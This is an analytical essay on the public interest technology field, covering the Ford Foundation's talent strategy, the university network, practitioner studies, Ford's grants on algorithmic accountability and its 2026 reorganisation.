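Some cities are hiring public interest technologists. In July 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced five "Public Interest Technology Crews" of engineers, designers, product managers and researchers to work alongside city agencies. The first will build a website for complaints about subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (2026). Rockefeller is supporting one of the five. Five teams won't absorb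 the graduates of 63 universities, but a large public employer now has jobs under the name that Ford promoted.

### The licence that never came

Slaughter and Walker wanted public interest technologists to have a professional licence, which they called a "CPIT", similar to the credential lawyers already had. Nobody seems to have adopted the proposal. Universities award degrees and certificates in the subject, but there is no common exam. Each university decides what to teach, and PIT-UN encourages every member to develop its own "flavor".

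Licensing works for lawyers because courts refuse to hear unlicensed ones. No one has that power over a technologist who advises a charity. Licensing would also require agreement on what a public interest technologist must know, yet roughly 58 per cent of the practitioners surveyed for *#MoreThanCode*, a 2018 study by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, didn't think of themselves as technologists. An exam that tested engineering would have shut out many of them, but employers would have learned little from one that didn't.

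### What practitioners say about the work

For *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (2025), Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers asked senior people in the field how it was developing. All three had worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In 2020 the group set out to redesign the job of its chief technology officer. It found that its technologists, who sat in a separate team, were too far from the policy work, so it moved them into the other teams.

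The study began with 11 interviews in May and June 2021, each lasting 45 minutes to an hour. The researchers found the first interviewees through the centre's contacts and the rest through those interviewees. Eight of the 11 were men, eight worked in the United States, and all had at least ten years' experience. In August 2023 the researchers held an online discussion with 20 people, including eight of the original 11, who had been asked to read a draft beforehand. The findings therefore describe the field before the federal cuts, although the paper appeared after them.

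Several interviewees hesitated to call themselves technologists. Some had been doing the work since the early 2000s and only later learned that it was called public interest technology. One said that lawyers had developed "the whole public interest lens". This supports a modest view of Ford's role, that the foundations gave a name and more money to existing work.

Interviewees were gloomier about careers. One asked, "What do you study? Where do you go after?" and thought the lack of an answer made it hard to attract people. Another complained that outsiders "have no clue that this role exists". Participants in the later discussion agreed that the lack of rewards and measures of success was a major obstacle. One interviewee saw no established route between non-profits and companies, which matters because companies pay so much more.

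The most common problems at work were isolation and being left out of decisions. A charity often has only one technologist, who has nobody to learn from, so interviewees valued conferences, informal meetings and paid time for study. They also wanted to sit with the policy staff instead of in a separate department. The group disagreed sharply over one interviewee's remark that it is easier to teach an activist about technology than "to put a heart into an engineer". Some thought it was a fair warning about engineers who take charge of social problems, while others found it insulting.

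Knodel and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their sample, which includes no one who tried to enter the field and failed, or who entered and left. The problems are probably worse than the study suggests, since even people who had succeeded could not describe a normal career. If a profession requires a normal career path, one had not formed by 2023. There was a recognisable community, with meetings, mailing lists and some senior posts, but newcomers still had to improvise.

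### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint is that the label is too vague, and Knodel and colleagues agree that the field is "defined and plagued by its expansiveness". Its defenders reply that a broad name keeps people together. The security expert Bruce Schneier concedes that not everyone likes it but calls it "the best umbrella term". The breadth is useful for a conference or a university network that wants as many people as possible, but much less so on a job application, because an employer can't tell from the label whether the applicant writes software or lobbies legislators.

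Washington and Cheung (2024), in *Towards defining the public interest in technology*, question the "public interest" half of the label. They use the history of open spaces and transport networks to argue that earlier projects made assumptions about who counted as the public, and that benefits and harms can fall heavily on particular groups. Ford accepts the point and has made it a slogan, telling technologists to stop saying "tech for good" and ask "good for whom?"

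Some practitioners in *#MoreThanCode* saw public interest technology as a top-down idea, "predominantly white, male, D.C.-focused, and funder-driven". PIT-UN has responded to the criticism about race by recruiting widely. Of its 63 members in 2023, 20 were minority-serving institutions, including six historically black colleges and universities.

PIT-UN's rules for the 2026 events go further. Local people must approve the problem and be paid for their time, and judges can take ten points off a team that treats a political problem as a technical one. PIT-UN gives the example of tenants who object to landlords using software to coordinate rent rises. A team that builds them a website for tracking rents gives them information, but they asked for a way to hold the landlords to account. The rules are a serious answer to the criticism, though they require a lot of a university that will receive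 at most $18,000.

The charge that the field depends on its funders is harder to answer. Ford and its partners paid for the early studies, helped launch the university network, PIT-UN, and supplied much of its money. They have known about the problem for years and have kept trying to bring in other donors. Siegel Family Endowment's *Tech Together 2025* (2025) describes one attempt, an annual gathering for people with money to invest in the field. But these donors are mostly foundations too, whereas public interest law came to get nearly half its income from government. PIT-UN has found no comparable source, and its grants fell within two years of the end of Ford's special fund.

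## How far did the strategy shape Ford's grants on algorithms and AI?

Ford's Technology and Society programme has supported work on algorithmic accountability, which uses research, advocacy and law to make people who build or use automated decision systems answer for their effects. The programme also ran Ford's efforts to train and employ public interest technologists. This talent strategy probably gave the programme more people and money, but Ford's interest in algorithms seems to come mainly from its older commitments to civil rights and its 2015 decision to concentrate on inequality.

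### Algorithms in "A Pivotal Moment"

Freedman Consulting mentions algorithms on the first page of "A Pivotal Moment", noting that some companies were automating their hiring, "sparking concerns about equity and potential bias". The footnote cites a 2015 article in The Atlantic whose headline is a question about whether algorithms should make hiring decisions "For More Workplace Diversity", so people were also discussing the software as a possible cure for bias. Freedman doesn't pursue either possibility there. Hiring, political debate on Facebook and school assignments on the web are among several examples of how far technology had spread.

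Freedman also profiles Data & Society, an institute founded in 2013 that studies the social, cultural and ethical problems new technology causes. It had launched six research initiatives, and White House reports had taken up some of its themes and proposals. Freedman uses it as an example of how to attract recruits by publicising successes. It could also have illustrated a proposal to fund more such research, but none of the 26 interventions has that as its main aim.

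Some interviewees came closer to the subject. One researcher wanted people working on mass incarceration to understand that "technology is about to disrupt everything that they're doing". A researcher also said that Palantir, a data analysis company, embedded its people in organisations, and thought "social-justice-minded tech people" should be embedded too. An advocate found it strange that computer science students so rarely took ethics classes. Freedman treats these remarks as arguments for better translation between fields, more networking and broader courses. Another researcher recommended "algorithmic thinking", by which they meant teaching children to solve a problem in steps, like a recipe.

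Freedman's idea of the public interest was also broad enough to include work that critics of surveillance oppose. One of Freedman's models for student incentives is the Stokes scholarship, through which the National Security Agency (NSA) gives minority students $30,000 a year for tuition and employs them in the summer. Less than three years earlier, leaked documents had revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance, which Freedman mentions in a footnote on the first page. A strategy that covers both the NSA's recruits and civil liberties groups' technologists gives a foundation little guidance on what either should work on, so it is unlikely to have led Ford to algorithmic accountability by itself.

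### The older work on civil rights

In 2014, two years before "A Pivotal Moment", a group of advocates and technologists drew up the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. The education fund of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, brought together the group, which the Ford Foundation calls the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table. Ford's first report on technical talent had come out only in December 2013. It might have encouraged advocates to work with technologists, but it dealt with a shortage of staff and is an unlikely source for the principles.

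Ford says the principles became the foundation for long-standing efforts against bias in data-driven decisions. It also credits the Table with helping to bring about Google's ban on targeted advertisements for predatory payday loans, and city and state bans on facial recognition. These would be impressive results, because they changed what a large company and some public bodies could do. But Ford doesn't explain who persuaded Google or which legislators used the principles, so the Table may have been one influence among several.

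Inside Ford, the same people worked on talent and on algorithms. The director of Technology and Society joined the foundation in 2014 and, as a senior programme officer, led grantmaking both to support public interest technologists and to challenge "discriminatory predictive technologies", according to Ford's staff biography *Lori McGlinchey*. New America's *Michelle Shevin* places the manager of the Catalyst Fund in the same team. Given this overlap, it would be misleading to say that one line of work simply grew out of the other.

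Still, Ford's stated reasons suggest that it wanted technologists because it already wanted better protection of people's rights. Ford says on its strategy page that lawyers and policy experts lead the regulation of technology and can't keep up with technical change unless they have technologists on their teams.

Grants on algorithms and AI also fit Ford's broader mission. Darren Walker, then president, focused the foundation on fighting inequality in 2015 (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). A funder with that mission has good reason to worry about software that discriminates in hiring or policing, even if there is no shortage of technologists.

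### How technologists could influence grants

From autumn 2016 Ford placed technology fellows in its own programme areas. A programme officer who funds criminal justice groups may not notice that courts have started using software to predict who will reoffend, or may not know how to judge a proposal to test it. A fellow in the same programme area can help with both. These placements were probably the most direct way the talent strategy influenced grants on algorithms, but their influence is hard to trace because grant descriptions rarely mention advice given in meetings.

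Ford was still recruiting fellows in 2026. Ford's *Technology Fellow* advertised a two-year post on AI and philanthropy, reporting to the director of Technology and Society. The fellow would help Ford's staff judge when to use AI. Another Ford listing for the same post adds training sessions and advice on technology strategies. That advice could affect grants, but most of the job concerns Ford's own use of AI. Ford sought a second fellow to help grantees protect themselves against digital attacks.

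Technologists can also work for the organisations that Ford supports. In Massachusetts, Paola Villarreal worked with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union's state branch. Their work led to the largest dismissal of wrongful convictions in American history, according to a Stanford Social Innovation Review series that Ford sponsored. Ford Foundation's *The Urgent Work of Our Moment* puts the number at 21,000. The case is a strong example of what the talent strategy was meant to achieve. It also suggests a way round a weakness in the comparison with law, because a technologist who works with lawyers can use the lawyers' power to make an institution respond. It is much weaker evidence about AI grants, because Villarreal helped to challenge convictions, not an automated system.

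The strategy could also have mattered by giving groups more money to hire technologists. Around 2021 Technology and Society had 118 grantees, and its regular annual budget came to about $120,000 per grantee. The AI fellow's advertised salary in 2026 was at least $166,000. The comparison is rough, since Ford probably paid some of the 118 from other funds and charities' salaries are often lower. But an average grant from the regular budget could not easily have covered an experienced technologist's salary and other expenses. The Catalyst Fund, which came directly from the talent strategy, would have made such hiring easier where its money reached advocacy groups.

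### From "potential bias" to "good for whom?"

Ford's language about technology became more critical. In 2016 Freedman wrote of "potential bias" in hiring software. About five years later Ford wrote on its strategy page that "biased algorithms have led to more police in communities of color", without naming a city or study. The difference may be partly because Freedman, a consultancy, was writing for five foundations, while Ford was writing for itself.

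The slogan "good for whom?" dates from the same period. It appears on a Ford Foundation page that gives the university network 43 members, so the page was written between early 2020 and autumn 2023. Ford said that "tech for good" was not enough. Asking "good for whom?" may lead a technologist to improve a benefits website, or to conclude that the police should not have facial recognition, and a foundation that takes the question seriously has to be willing to fund both kinds of work.

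This made criticism of AI part of public interest technology almost by definition. The series Ford sponsored includes articles about recruiting technologists to government and one that calls for AI research free from "corporate profit motives". Ford also lists the Partnership on AI as an example of public interest technology in the private sector. The partnership brings companies together with universities, media organisations and civil society, so a researcher who wants independence from companies may well object to it.

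Counting every grant that Ford labels "public interest technology" would overstate the strategy's influence, because the label covers work that began without the strategy. For example, Ford now lists the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table under that label, although the Table's principles are older than "A Pivotal Moment".

### What would Ford have funded anyway?

The strategy best explains the university network and the Catalyst Fund, which were meant to build a profession. It also explains most of the fellowships. Without the strategy, Ford would probably still have supported the Table and campaigns against surveillance and biased software. The Ford Foundation's *Program Officer*, an undated job advertisement for Technology and Society, lists three kinds of work the programme supports: public understanding of technology's effects, rules that protect civil and human rights, and a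 positive vision of technology's role in equality. None of these is meant to increase the supply of technologists, although the programme also invests in individuals.

The strategy's influence on grants to research institutes is harder to judge. Data & Society already existed when Freedman interviewed people for "A Pivotal Moment", so the report cannot be the reason it was founded. But such institutes employ people who combine technical and social knowledge, and one scholar had told Freedman that there were few jobs for people like that. A grant to such an institute could therefore support both the talent strategy and algorithmic accountability, and Ford could truthfully give either as its purpose.

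The growth of AI gave Ford another reason to act. Walker, a philanthropist, and Taneja, a venture capitalist, wrote in The Washington Post that machine learning could reshape the future "for good and for ill" and called this "a perilous moment". By then, a foundation concerned with inequality would have found AI hard to ignore, whatever it believed about the job market for technologists.

Comparing individual grants before and after February 2016 would give a firmer answer. The strategy would deserve much of the credit if the later grants on algorithms paid mainly for jobs for technologists, but little if they went mainly to civil rights and privacy groups that Ford already supported, for the same sort of campaigning. My guess is that the strategy changed who did the work more than what the work was about.

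### The reorganisation of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 Heather Gerken, Ford's president for less than a year, announced a new direction, which the Ford Foundation (2026) described as support for the preconditions for democracies to thrive. Lake lists the seven programmes that will make grants: racial justice, gender equality, safety and justice, inclusive economies, democratic governance, information as a public good and global cooperation. None is named for technology, whereas in 2025 the *Grants Database* on Ford's website still listed Technology and Society as one of nine programmes.

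Pollard (2026) reports in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more* that programmes outside the new plan will eventually end. From January 2027, staff will move into three temporary units, which will manage existing grants while new ones begin. Ford expects to award about $700 million in 2027 and will publish the seven strategies in stages during the year. It would not identify which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose money, and Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programmes, said it was "too early to say". Pollard does not mention the Technology and Society programme. None of the seven strategies has technology in its name, which suggests that the programme will not survive in its present form, but its grants could continue elsewhere.

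Gerken set out the reasoning in a report to the trustees, *How We Meet This Moment*. Luttig (2026), a former federal judge who strongly supports the plan, quotes Ford's explanation of the governance programme in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call*. The programme includes rebuilding "governing institutions that have been dismantled or degraded", which could cover technologists in government, especially after the closure of the federal team 18F. Luttig describes the information programme as defending a media environment that strengthens democracy, and work on disinformation would fit there easily. Grants on facial recognition could go to safety and justice, and grants on discriminatory hiring software to racial justice or inclusive economies.

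A university network would be harder to place, because its graduates might work on any of the seven subjects and each programme could reasonably expect another to pay for it. If Ford divides the work by subject, algorithmic accountability will probably be safer than the effort to build a profession. But a racial justice officer and a policing officer might each fund studies of similar software without knowing enough to compare them. Technology fellows in each programme could reduce that problem, as they were supposed to do in 2016.

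The new grant terms may help the organisations that remain. In November the Ford Foundation promised to give at least half of its annual programme budget as general support lasting three to five years. One of Freedman's interviewees had asked for ten years, but even three would let a small charity offer a technologist more than a short contract. From 2028 Ford will also spend 5 per cent of the programme budget on strengthening institutions, eight times what it now spends on dedicated support for this. Some of that money will go to outside providers of services such as digital security, which could give technologists work even at organisations that cannot afford to employ one.
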